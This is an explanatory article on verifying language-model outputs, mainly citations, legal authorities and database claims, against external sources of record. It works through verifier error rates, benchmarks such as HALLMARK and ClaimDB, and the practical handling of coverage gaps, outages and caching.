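# Checking language model outputs against live databases, and testing the checker

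## What external verification is and how a verifier can be wrong

Language models write fluently even when they get facts wrong, but anyone can look up some kinds of facts. A reference to a journal article should match an entry in a bibliographic index, a software package should appear in its registry, and a statement about what a gene does should agree with a curated biological database. External verification means running such lookups automatically on a model's output. The generator is the model that wrote the text. The source of record is the database, registry or index treated as the authority for that kind of claim. The verifier is the whole system that takes the output, consults the source and returns a verdict, including its queries, its matching rules and any language model it uses.

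References are the best-measured case, partly because they are unusually easy to check, since an author list either matches the published byline or does not. Human readers also miss errors in them. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported 100 fabricated references in 51 of them, even though three or more reviewers had read each paper.

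### One reference, step by step

Suppose a model writes a bibliography entry for "Attention Is All You Want", with the same authors, year and venue as "Attention Is All You Need", a famous machine-learning paper from 2017. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of citation verifiers, uses this title as an example of a reference one word away from a real one.

The verifier that Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe is simple enough to follow by hand. It first extracts the claim: text-matching rules break the reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. If the rules cannot parse a reference, it comes out undecided. The program then forms its queries. It looks up the DOI, if there is one, in Crossref, the main registry of DOIs, and it searches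 for the title both there and in Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers. Each title search retrieves up to five candidate records. Matching comes next, and here the program gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.60·t + 0.20·a + 0.15·y + 0.05·v

In the score, t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' last names, y is the agreement on the year (1 if exact, 0.5 if one year off, otherwise 0) and v is the similarity of the venues. The best score determines the label, which is "Existing" at 0.85 or more, "Unresolved" from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "Fabricated" below 0.60 or when there is no candidate. These labels correspond to pass, abstain and flag, the three verdicts any verifier can give.

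If the search finds the real paper in this example, the verifier passes the wrong reference. The title measure compares shared words and ignores their order, so it scores the two titles, which differ only in "Want" and "Need", at about 0.89. Authors, year and venue agree, so the total is 0.60 × 0.89 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.93. Even if the venue names did not match at all, the score would only drop to 0.88. The lookup returned the correct record, but one wrong word lowers the weighted average too little to bring it below the threshold of 0.85. Zhao and colleagues chose that threshold because candidates above it consistently turned out to be the right paper despite small differences in the details. It is therefore good for identifying which paper a reference means, but poor for checking whether the reference is accurate.

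The verifier would usually flag a reference to a nonexistent paper, as intended, because it would find no good candidate. It can also fail to confirm a real paper. If the title matches exactly but the record's author and venue fields do not, and the year is off by one, the score is 0.675 and the verifier abstains.

Other verifiers follow much the same process but differ in the details. *CiteAudit*, a 2026 benchmark and checking system, separates extraction, retrieval, matching, reasoning and judgment into distinct steps. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a tool that queries Crossref first, then adds Semantic Scholar and another index, OpenAlex, if the first match is weak or a field looks wrong. It measures title similarity by counting single-character edits, so the "Want" and "Need" titles score roughly 0.81. A tool that checked only whether the DOI resolves would accept the entry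 if it carried the real paper's DOI. Comparing the titles separately after the match catches this error.

### Checking from memory, and searching first

It takes less work to ask the generator whether its own answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a 2026 study of self-verification, compares this self-check with a simpler signal, the average likelihood the model gave its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check helped several models, Qwen-7B most clearly. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, it made results worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model of similar size. The gains were also smaller when the self-check was compared with a stronger likelihood measure.

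*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, a 2026 position paper, argues that self-checks measure a model's internal state rather than its agreement with the truth. If training has left a false reference in the model, every fresh sample may repeat it, and a majority vote among the samples will then confirm it. A second model helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the error. Even so, in tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of bad references from memory alone, though it also flagged 16% of good ones. Most of the models they tested did much worse on papers published after the models' training data ended, and a live index should help with those.

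Giving the generator a search engine differs from external verification. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for their bibliography entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy per field was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this gap to the models relying on memory even when they could search, though their own follow-up check suggests that slow indexing of the newest papers explains some of it. When the models revised their entries against publishers' records in a separate step, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

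Web addresses show the same gap. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten search-equipped systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no snapshot in the Wayback Machine, the largest public archive of the web. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had a snapshot. This suggests that those models composed the addresses instead of copying them from search results, although nobody outside the company can inspect the retrieval system to confirm it. Retrieval gives the generator good material before it writes but doesn't check the finished text, as verification does.

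### What a lookup can and cannot establish

An outside source is useful mainly because its errors have different causes from the model's. An index may lack a regional journal, but that gap is unrelated to why a model invented a title, so the two errors are less likely to coincide than those of two similar models. A lookup also leaves a record that a person can open and compare with the model's output.

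Absence from an index is weaker evidence of fabrication than it looks, because source coverage, the share of real items that a database contains, is never complete, and extraction errors can prevent a match. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a 2026 study of references in research papers, a first pass matched 95.1% of references. Better title extraction cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar then matched some of the rest. But a fairly steady share of references had gone unmatched until late 2022, before language models could plausibly have written many of them. The study therefore treats that older rate as the pipeline's own error and counts only the excess above it as hallucination. This is a sound way to estimate a total, but it doesn't label individual references, so it can't help someone decide whether a particular one is real.

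A match shows only that the source of record contains an item with these details. The cited paper may still not support the sentence that cites it, and if the record is wrong, the verifier will be wrong too.

### The four outcomes and the rates

An output is either wrong or correct, and a verifier that decides either flags it or passes it, which makes four outcomes. Take 1,000 outputs of which 300 are wrong, and a verifier that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones:

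| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (detected errors) | 35 (false alarms) | 275 |
| Passed | 60 (missed errors) | 665 (correct passes) | 725 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a correct output that the verifier flags, and a missed error is a wrong output that it passes. Each column gives one of the two rates that describe the verifier. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier flags, 240 out of 300, or 0.80. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, 35 out of 700, or 0.05.

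Users see the verdict but not the truth, so they usually want to read along the rows instead. Flag precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 240 out of 275, or 87.3%. Pass reliability is the share of passed outputs that are correct, here 665 out of 725, or 91.7%. Before any check, 70% of the outputs were correct, so the verifier has helped a good deal, but about one in twelve passed outputs is still wrong.

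The totals supply two more figures. The base rate is the true share of wrong outputs, 30%. The apparent error rate is the share that the verifier flags, 27.5%. With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

- apparent error rate = πd + (1 − π)f
- flag precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]
- pass reliability = (1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − d)]

All three depend on π, so they can change even when the verifier doesn't. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for conference papers, 1,000 references contain 20 wrong ones. The same verifier catches 16 of them, misses 4 and raises 49 false alarms. Flag precision drops to 25%. Pass reliability rises to 99.6%, but 98% of the references were correct before any checking. The apparent error rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, whereas at the earlier base rate it was slightly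 too low.

Abstentions complicate the count. The decided share is the share of items on which the verifier gives a verdict, and a verifier can look much better if its abstentions quietly leave the table. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of their verdicts by hand. The human checkers judged 45 of the references fabricated, and of those 45 the program had flagged 29, passed none and abstained on 16. Its detection rate is therefore 29 out of 45, or 64%. Drop the abstentions and it becomes 29 out of 29, a perfect score from the same program on the same references. The decided share in that sample was 65%. (The researchers drew the sample by category, so none of these figures carries over directly to the full set, where the program abstained on 36% to 61% of references depending on the model and prompt. The human checkers could not settle 18 of the 100 either.)

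Real verifiers can be a long way from the tidy one in the table. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five citation checkers on a test set, meaning items with known correct verdicts that serve to measure a verifier and play no part in tuning it. Theirs held 104 references, 33 of them problematic. Their counts give these rates:

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flag precision | Pass reliability |
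|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 95% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 91% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 67% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 77% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. Treating every flagged reference as bad would have given an error rate of 65%, when the true rate was 32%. HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones. Its pass reliability was 67%, no better than the 68% a reader would get by accepting every reference unchecked.

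The sample covers only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problems, so the tools could easily rank differently on another sample. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference layout, which may have lowered its score. "Problematic" also covered wrong venues and outdated publication status, which a tool that only checks whether a paper exists will miss. It is harder to attribute the high false alarm rates to these limitations, since all five tools flagged more than a quarter of the sound references.

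### Two meanings of "false positive"

In citation checking, a false positive is a correct reference that the verifier flags. In work on training models, the term means nearly the reverse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. In that setting, a false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward. The meanings differ because a "positive" is whatever the checker looks for, which is errors in citation checking and right answers in reward programs.

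In the training literature, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, or one minus the detection rate. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected, which is the false alarm rate. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and passed none of the wrong ones. The language model tested alongside it passed 33.6% of the wrong answers.

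Youden's index, J, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and it is the same whichever outcome counts as positive. A J of zero means that the verdicts carry no information. The verifier in the worked example has a J of 0.75, and HalRef had a J of about −0.02 on the 104 references. Precision does depend on which outcome counts as positive. Zhao and colleagues report a precision of 0.97 for "Existing", which is a pass reliability, and 0.88 for "Fabricated", which is a flag precision.

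HALLMARK uses "false positive rate" in the citation-checking sense, as the share of valid entries that a tool wrongly flags. The benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 valid and 1,490 faulty, and sorts the faults into 14 types, from DOIs that do not resolve to near-miss titles like the one above. Kim and colleagues built it because conferences had begun screening submissions with checkers that nobody had compared on common data. Of the 13 independent tools in its main comparison, 12 are language models answering from memory, and only one, a bare DOI lookup, consults an outside source. Kim and colleagues also tested their own full lookup tool, bibtex-updater, but they developed it alongside the list of fault types and ask readers to treat its scores as an upper bound.

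## Deciding what to check and what counts as an error

Detection and false alarm rates can't be calculated until someone has decided which outputs are wrong. With references, this is harder when the paper is real but the citation names the wrong conference. With ordinary prose, someone must first decide what to check, because one sentence can make several statements and a lookup may settle only some of them.

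### Splitting a text into claims

A verifier may have to check several claims in one sentence, such as "In Mata v. Avianca, a federal court in New York fined the plaintiff's lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 because they had cited cases that ChatGPT invented, and judges have been less forgiving since." It can use court records to check whether the case exists, which court decided it and when. To check the amount of the fine and the reason for it, it has to retrieve and read the decision. It should abstain on the claim about judges until someone defines "less forgiving", perhaps as a higher average fine, and finds a source that records it.

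Each claim has to make sense alone, because the query will contain nothing else. "They had cited invented cases" can't be checked until a name replaces "they". Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write claims about databases for their test set, *ClaimDB*, and three other models to screen them. The screening models marked 1.7% of the claims as not self-contained, for instance because they referred to a question that the verifier wouldn't see. Each claim came from a single question-and-answer pair, which has little context to lose, so claims taken from long documents probably have this problem more often.

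Qualifications are harder to restore than names. "In mice, blocking this protein slowed tumour growth" becomes a different claim if the splitter drops "in mice", and the verifier may then flag something the generator never wrote. The splitter can also lose the links between statements. If it splits the Mata sentence into "the lawyers cited invented cases" and "the court fined the lawyers", both claims can pass without anyone checking whether the invented cases were the reason for the fine.

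Splitting sentences into claims also changes the false alarm rate. If a verifier has a false alarm rate of 5% per claim and its false alarms are independent, it has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of flagging at least one claim in a sentence that makes five correct ones. A reader who distrusts any sentence with a flagged claim therefore sees a false alarm rate of 23% for such sentences. Systems that split medical answers into atomic facts have this problem with every long answer. A published rate is hard to interpret without its unit, such as claim or sentence.

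### Claims that need a calculation

Some claims can't be checked against a single record. In August 2025, Donald Trump said Washington's homicide rate was 41 per 100,000 people, the highest he could find anywhere. Theologitis and colleagues use this as an example of a claim that public data can test, since the city's police release a file of individual crimes. The file doesn't give the rate, so a verifier has to select the homicides for some period, count them and divide by the population. It also needs data from other cities to check the comparison.

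ClaimDB contains 53,368 claims about 80 real databases, with an average of 11.3 tables and 4.6 million records behind each claim. Theologitis and colleagues started from an existing collection of questions paired with database queries. They kept only queries that sort, total or average many records, or that combine at least three tables, which excluded simple lookups such as the name of a city's mayor. They then ran each query and had GPT-5 write claims that the answer supports, claims that it contradicts and claims that the database cannot settle. As text, the evidence for one claim would average 110 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), while long-context models accept one or two million. The verifier therefore cannot read all the evidence and has to do the calculation by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language.

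Thirty models checked about 1,000 claims, split evenly among the three possible answers, with up to 20 database calls per claim. GPT-5 mini did best, with 82.7% correct. Seventeen of the 30 scored below 55%, and guessing would score 33%. Without the database, GPT-5 mini fell to 36.7%, so it wasn't remembering the answers. Its errors came more often from queries that ran but were wrong for the claim than from faulty syntax. Its queries ran 93% of the time, and failed queries were as common for claims it got right as for claims it got wrong.

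GPT-5 mini recognised 95% of the contradicted claims but only 75% of the supported ones. It almost never abstained on either, so its false alarm rate was close to 25%. It also gave a verdict on 22% of the claims that the database could not settle. Qwen3, an open model, abstained too often, on roughly half of the claims it could have decided. All of these models were small or mid-sized and most date from 2025, so the largest current ones may well do better.

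Claims about small tables are much easier to check. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports 94.3% accuracy on TabFact, an older test whose tables fit into a model's context. That result comes from a different system and different claims, so the gap between the two scores is only a rough guide to how much larger data reduces accuracy.

### The date of a claim

A homicide rate applies to a specific period, but sentences in the present tense often leave the period out. "American courts defer to agencies under Chevron" was true on 1 June 2024 and false a month later, because the Supreme Court overruled that 1984 decision on 28 June. Each claim therefore needs an "as of" date, the day it is supposed to hold. For most claims, this is the date of the document.

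The result of a check also depends on the date of the source. Theologitis and colleagues warn that their labels hold only for the fixed copies of the databases they used. A list of the five schools with the lowest enrolment can change with the next release, so a verifier that consulted the new figures could reach a correct verdict and still be marked wrong because the labels reflect the old ones.

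Some court filings cite outdated law, and Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors in filings, has a separate category for this error. For Lewis v. Eagle County Government, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law. A lookup that confirmed only that the law had once been in force would accept the repealed one. For this reason, *Citation Grounding*, a measure for legal citations, includes validity at the relevant date. It classed 13% to 21% of citations as hallucinated across five systems tested on 100 questions about Ukrainian law.

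It is harder to check whether a court opinion is out of date, because its text cannot mention a later opinion that overruled it, so the verifier has to find the later one. To test whether AI can recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another, Free Law Project (2025) mixed 149 opinions known to have been overruled with others to make a set of about 1,000.

### Existence, details and support

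Once a claim about a cited item has a date, a checker can test it at three levels. An existence check looks for the item in the source of record. A detail check compares the output's description of the item, including any quotation, with the item itself. A support check tests whether the item's content supports the statement that cites it.

A brief might argue that courts dismiss lawsuits as a penalty for invented citations, and cite Mata v. Avianca with a page number and a quotation. The existence check finds the case in a court database. The detail check passes if the volume and page number lead to Mata, the court and year match, and the quoted words appear on the cited page. Even if the citation passes both checks, it fails the support check, because the penalty in Mata was a $5,000 fine and an order to send letters to the client and to judges, not dismissal. Charlotin counts all three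 kinds of error in the filing that led to Mata, with ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

The levels also need different data. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that database lookups can catch nonexistent cases and mismatched case names. Catching wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented holdings requires the text of the opinion. The related paper *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and presents a test set of 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors.

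Checking only that a cited case exists misses errors that judges punish. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, lawyers at a Maryland firm researched their cases in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and then edited the briefs with an AI system, which introduced inaccurate quotations. An existence check would probably have passed those citations, since the lawyers did their research before using the AI system. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited rulings or misrepresented. The lawyer knew that an earlier draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it.

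Rules and products tend not to cover whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The wording doesn't require filers to check for support, though "accurately" could be stretched to include it. CiteSentinel, a commercial checker described in The Daily Record's article, flags cases and statutes that might not exist, and its makers are still working on checking whether a case supports the point.

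Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), an announcement of 30 October, describes Mellea-LRC, a tool built by two master's students. It extracts the case citations from a filing, then checks that each is authentic and supports the document's content. The tool runs on IBM's Mellea framework, which repeats a call to a language model until the output satisfies rules written as ordinary code. Such rules can ensure that a verdict has the right form, but not that it is correct.

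The team tested Mellea-LRC on 26 public court filings, all containing falsified citations. The tool can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement gives no detection rate or false alarm rate and doesn't mention quotations. Because the sample had no clean filings, the test also couldn't measure how often the tool flags an error-free document. The team has released a dataset for testing and validation, so others can measure these rates.

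### Identifiers without support

In biomedical text, relevant database records can exist without supporting what a language model writes. *BIOGEN* (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains what groups of bacterial genes have in common. The system retrieves records from PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, and UniProt, a protein database, and a language model writes several sentences interpreting each group. Three "critics" score the text. One counts PubMed records specific to the genes, another assesses whether the text agrees with the evidence, and the third looks for unsupported claims.

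The main measure is the share of interpretations without a verifiable identifier, such as a PubMed number. It was 0.10 for the language model alone and 0.00 with retrieval. The comparison covered ten gene groups, so the whole improvement comes from one interpretation. The measure is also lenient, since an interpretation counts as verified if it contains a single correctly formatted identifier.

Adding the critics left the rate at 0.00, the lowest possible value. The critics were meant to judge whether the evidence supported the claims, which counting identifiers cannot measure. With the critics, the text's similarity to descriptions in KEGG, a curated database of gene functions, rose slightly, from 0.323 to 0.342, but text can resemble a description without being supported by the paper it cites.

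Hossain and colleagues examined 372 retrieved records and found that 99.7% did not mention the relevant gene by any of its names. An interpretation can therefore cite a real article about *Salmonella* beside a claim about a gene that the article never discusses. A "High confidence" label doesn't rule this out, because it ranks an interpretation against others in the same run. One interpretation received the label with a score of 0.45 out of 1. Hossain and colleagues plan to check manually whether the citations fit the claims.

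Even the result for identifiers is uncertain. In a separate experiment with retrieval but no critics, every interpretation lacked a verifiable identifier (a rate of 1.00). Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the missing critics, but the main comparison also includes a version with retrieval and no critics, and its rate was 0.00.

### When the paper is real but the reference is wrong

HALLMARK leaves support aside and tests only a reference's details, yet even there the definition of an error is open to dispute. Kim and colleagues group its 14 error types by the effort a person would need to find them:

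| Effort | Error types |
|---|---|
| One lookup or none | DOI that doesn't resolve; invented venue; placeholder authors; year in the future |
| Comparing several fields | real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; wrong authors; preprint cited as a published paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; shortened author list without "et al." |
| Comparing several sources or near-identical titles | title off by a word or two; entirely invented but realistic reference; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

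Six sub-tests identify what is wrong with a reference. They check whether the DOI resolves, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the fields are complete, and the databases agree. "Attention Is All You Want" fails only the tests for title and database agreement.

In four of the 14 types, the cited paper exists but the reference describes it inaccurately: the wrong venue, a preprint cited as published, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 verifier set-ups under different treatments of these four types. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into one number, with 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for chance. Under each treatment, the top-scoring set-up was either bibtex-updater alone or a cascade in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigates whatever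 bibtex-updater leaves undecided.

| Treatment of real papers with wrong details | Cascade | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count them as correct references | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The reversal in the last row comes from changing which references count as errors, while both tools' verdicts stay the same. This part of the benchmark has 312 valid references and 519 faulty ones, and 139 of the faulty ones describe a real paper inaccurately. The cascade flags about 18 of the valid references, a false alarm rate of 6%, and 138 of the 139 inaccurate ones. If those 139 count as correct, the cascade has 156 false alarms among 451 correct references, or 35%. The same change raises bibtex-updater's false alarms from 25 to about 108 of the 451, or 24%.

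Which errors to report depends on what the check is for. A copy-editor wants to know about a wrong venue, while a conference chair looking for fabricated papers may not. Conferences also differ on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Of two machine-learning conferences, ICML 2026 counts a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with even a roughly similar title, which excludes wrong venues and swapped authors, while ICLR 2026 included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

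Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that don't exist, but some of these entries correspond to real papers. The "wrong authors" entries keep a real paper's title and venue, and some of the near-miss titles differ from the real one only by a hyphen or a British spelling. A reader could still find those papers, and ICML's rule would excuse the errors, so none of the three treatments in the table matches ICML's definition.

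The treatment of the four disputed types would affect the ranking less if those errors were rarer. They make up 27% of the faulty references in this part of the benchmark, but only four of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues took from earlier investigations. All four were wrong venues, while 40 of the other cases were realistic inventions. However, those investigations were looking for fabricated references and may have overlooked many smaller mistakes.

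### A sample specification

A written specification settles these choices before anyone builds or tests the verifier, and it can be narrow. *CaseLaw Guard*, a checker for legal citations, guarantees only that a case exists. Its documentation excludes whether the case supports the claim it is cited for and whether it is still good law. Clej, in *uk-citation-verification*, separates British cases that are "not on register" from those that are "outside coverage", where a failed search does not show whether the case exists. The sample specification below applies both ideas to one kind of reference.

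| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A reference with a DOI gives the title, authors, journal and year of a journal article correctly. Support for the citing sentence is a separate claim. |
| Source of record | The DOI resolver for whether the DOI exists; Crossref for the article's details. |
| As-of date | The date of the manuscript. |
| Tolerance | Ignore capitals, accents, punctuation, hyphens and British or American spelling. Accept initials, standard journal abbreviations, "et al." after the first author, and either the online or the print year. Any other difference in the title's wording is an error. |
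| Flag | The resolver reports that the DOI doesn't exist, or a Crossref record unchanged since the manuscript's date differs beyond the tolerance in at least one field. |
| Pass | The Crossref record agrees with the reference in all four fields, within the tolerance. |
| Abstain | Anything else, including a failed lookup, a DOI that exists but has no Crossref record, a record with a missing field, and a mismatch with a record that has changed since the manuscript's date. |

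Under these rules, the verifier flags a reference if one word of the article's title has changed from "Need" to "Want", or if the article is real but the journal is wrong. A conference that follows ICML's definition would have to rewrite the claim and the flag rule before using the verifier. The verifier passes a reference with a missing hyphen. Kim and colleagues label some such entries as faulty, so a verifier that followed this specification perfectly would still miss errors on HALLMARK. References without a DOI, including any invented ones, need a separate specification, because the verifier has to search for them by title and decide what an empty result means.

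## Querying live sources: coverage, freshness and failed lookups

If a reference has no DOI, the verifier has to search for it by title, and sometimes the search finds nothing. How much this counts against the reference depends on how likely the search was to find the paper if it existed. Suppose that 2% of references are invented, that an invented reference never matches anything, and that the verifier flags whatever it can't find. Its false alarm rate is the share of real papers that the index lacks. If the index holds 95% of real papers, 29% of the flagged references are invented. That share rises to 67% at 99% coverage and falls to 6% at 70% coverage.

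These figures assume that every search works. If the index with 99% coverage fails to respond to one search in twenty, and the verifier treats each failure as an empty result, flag precision falls from 67% to 26%, which is lower than with the 95% index and no failures. Distinguishing failed searches from empty results takes a few lines of code, much less work than the index's operator would need to do to improve its coverage.

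### Choosing a source of record

The best authority for a claim often covers only a small part of what needs checking. The resolver at doi.org can settle whether a DOI exists, but only 46% of HALLMARK's valid references have one. Kim and colleagues tested a verifier that looked up DOIs and ran a few simple checks on years and author names. It flagged 22% of the faulty references. Checking the rest takes broader indexes, which are less authoritative and slower to update:

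| Source | What it can settle | Gaps and delays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| doi.org | Whether a DOI exists | No help with references that lack a DOI | No key |
| Crossref | The details registered for a DOI | Weeks to months behind on new preprints | No key |
| Semantic Scholar | Whether a matching paper turns up | Weeks to months behind on new preprints | Key needed for reliable use |
| OpenAlex | Whether a matching paper turns up | Weeks to months behind on new preprints | Key required since early 2026 |
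| arXiv | Whether a preprint exists | Has new preprints at once, but not the versions that journals and conferences publish | No key |

Because of these delays, a verifier should abstain when it can't find a reference from last month in Crossref, even if it would flag a missing paper from 2019. The right source also depends on the claim being checked. arXiv is the best place to look for a preprint that came out yesterday, but it can't be used to confirm that a conference later accepted the paper.

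Coverage also varies by field, so it should be measured by looking up real items of the kind the verifier will check. This tests the whole verifier, however, so failed lookups may not be due to gaps in the database. Kim and colleagues ran their tool, bibtex-updater, on 152 real biomedical references whose details they had copied from Crossref. It abstained on 71% of them, although Crossref held a record for every one. The tool expects full author names, a single publication year and exact venue names, as is usual in machine learning, but biomedical records often differ.

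Databases' access terms determine how many references a checker can practically look up. With its access keys, bibtex-updater took 2.4 seconds per reference. Kim and colleagues estimate that eight copies running in parallel would take about 42 hours to check a conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each. Under an older, stricter rate limit, the same job would take about 99 hours.

The source also has to be independent of the generator. If someone pastes a model's answer into a wiki and the verifier later consults that wiki, a match shows only that someone copied the answer. The risk is greatest with sources that anyone can add to, such as the open web and most software registries.

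### Failed lookups

HALLMARK's DOI check distinguishes failed lookups from DOIs that do not exist. It sends the DOI to doi.org, which normally redirects to the publisher's page, and flags the reference only if doi.org itself returns status code 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone"). It gives no verdict after a timeout, a block, a rate limit or a server error, or when the DOI is missing or malformed.

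A 404 from the publisher doesn't show that a DOI is invented, because doi.org can redirect only a DOI that exists. The publisher may have reorganised its website or may refuse automated requests. The strict rule misses some errors, since the verifier can't judge an invented DOI during an outage, but it can try again later.

Even a genuine 404 can mislead if the query was wrong. arXiv's registered DOIs have no version number, so doi.org would return a 404 for a real preprint's DOI if it ended in "v1". HALLMARK's program removes the suffix before querying. Software packages present a similar problem. Python code loads a popular image-processing library under the name cv2, but the package that installs it is called opencv-python, so a verifier that looked up "cv2" in the package registry would be checking the wrong name. The package checker in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) translates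 between the two kinds of name.

### Outages and blocked tools

During HALLMARK's evaluation, Semantic Scholar returned a 403 error (request refused) whenever the program used the team's access key. The program then switched, without reporting it, to Semantic Scholar's keyless access, which has tight rate limits. Kim and colleagues say the program also lost its keyless access to OpenAlex when OpenAlex began requiring a key in early 2026. They warn that a verifier that treats such failures as "no record found" will raise false alarms during an outage.

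A slower route to the same records doesn't have to change any verdicts if the program keeps trying until it gets a result. Verdicts can be wrong if it gives up and treats the failed lookup as a missing record. This risk is greatest for a verifier that flags a reference as soon as one of several databases returns nothing, because each added database is another one that can fail.

Kim and colleagues tried to run HaRC, a free reference checker, on 1,119 references, and it checked none of them. HaRC looks papers up in Google Scholar, which blocked its requests, and HaRC kept retrying. A file with a single reference didn't finish within 150 seconds. With a different setting, HaRC finished in seconds and returned the exit code for success, but gave no verdict. A Semantic Scholar API key didn't help, because the blocked lookups went to Google Scholar.

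The results file from one such run still looks normal. It records a detection rate of 21% and a false alarm rate of 4.5% over all 1,119 references, but every verdict came from the simple checks that HALLMARK runs before it calls a tool. Kim and colleagues left HaRC out of their comparison for this reason. Someone who had only the file could easily mistake HaRC for a cautious, rather weak verifier.

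Two control queries would catch most failures of this kind. Before a run, and every few hundred items during it, the verifier can look up one paper known to be in the source and one identifier known not to exist. The run should stop if the first lookup finds nothing, as would have happened with HaRC, or if the second finds a match.

### Retries, and what an interruption does to the figures

Retrying helps with temporary problems such as timeouts, server errors and rate limits. HALLMARK's lookup tools wait 10 to 15 seconds for a response and retry up to three times, pausing longer before each retry. Without these pauses, retries can keep a program above the rate limit that stopped it. A person has to fix a refused key or a blocked program, and HaRC's retries only made the failure take longer.

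A program also needs a rule for when to stop. HALLMARK's program stops after three consecutive errors and marks the remaining items undecided. This is safer than inventing verdicts, but it can distort the results, because an interruption removes a block of items instead of a random sample. In one test of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that answered from memory, connection errors left 151 of 448 references without a verdict. These included all 148 faulty references, so nobody could calculate a detection rate. The stopping rule would produce this pattern if the file listed the valid references first. Shuffling the items before the run would have spread the losses over both groups.

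Lost items, like abstentions, can change a published rate. On another set, errors left DeepSeek-R1 without a verdict on 180 of 831 references. Its detection rate was 81% on the remaining references, but counting the lost ones as passes lowers it to 64%.

Logs should also record why an item has no verdict. When Kim and colleagues tested two Claude models on biomedical references, a content filter blocked the responses for five real papers on viruses and immunity. It also blocked the responses for nine or ten faulty references, depending on the model, and the scoring counted these as missed errors. The released files list all of these cases as a generic parsing error, so readers can't tell that a filter was responsible or that rerunning the same queries wouldn't help.

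### Caching and stored records

A cache saves the result of each lookup so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat it. This reduces the load on the source and lets other people rerun a test after the database has changed. HALLMARK's cache for models with search tools files each result under a code computed from the tool's name and the exact query. Anyone can replay those lookups offline. The DOI check and bibtex-updater, when run alone, have no cache like this. Their published figures are based on the databases as of early May 2026, and a new run could give different results.

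By default, results in HALLMARK's cache never expire. This suits a benchmark, which should give the same answer every time, but it can cause errors in daily use, because a paper that Crossref lacks today may be there next month. A verifier used daily can keep matches for a long time, repeat empty searches after a few weeks, and leave failed lookups out of the cache. It should keep old entries when it adds new ones, since a change between two lookups can be informative.

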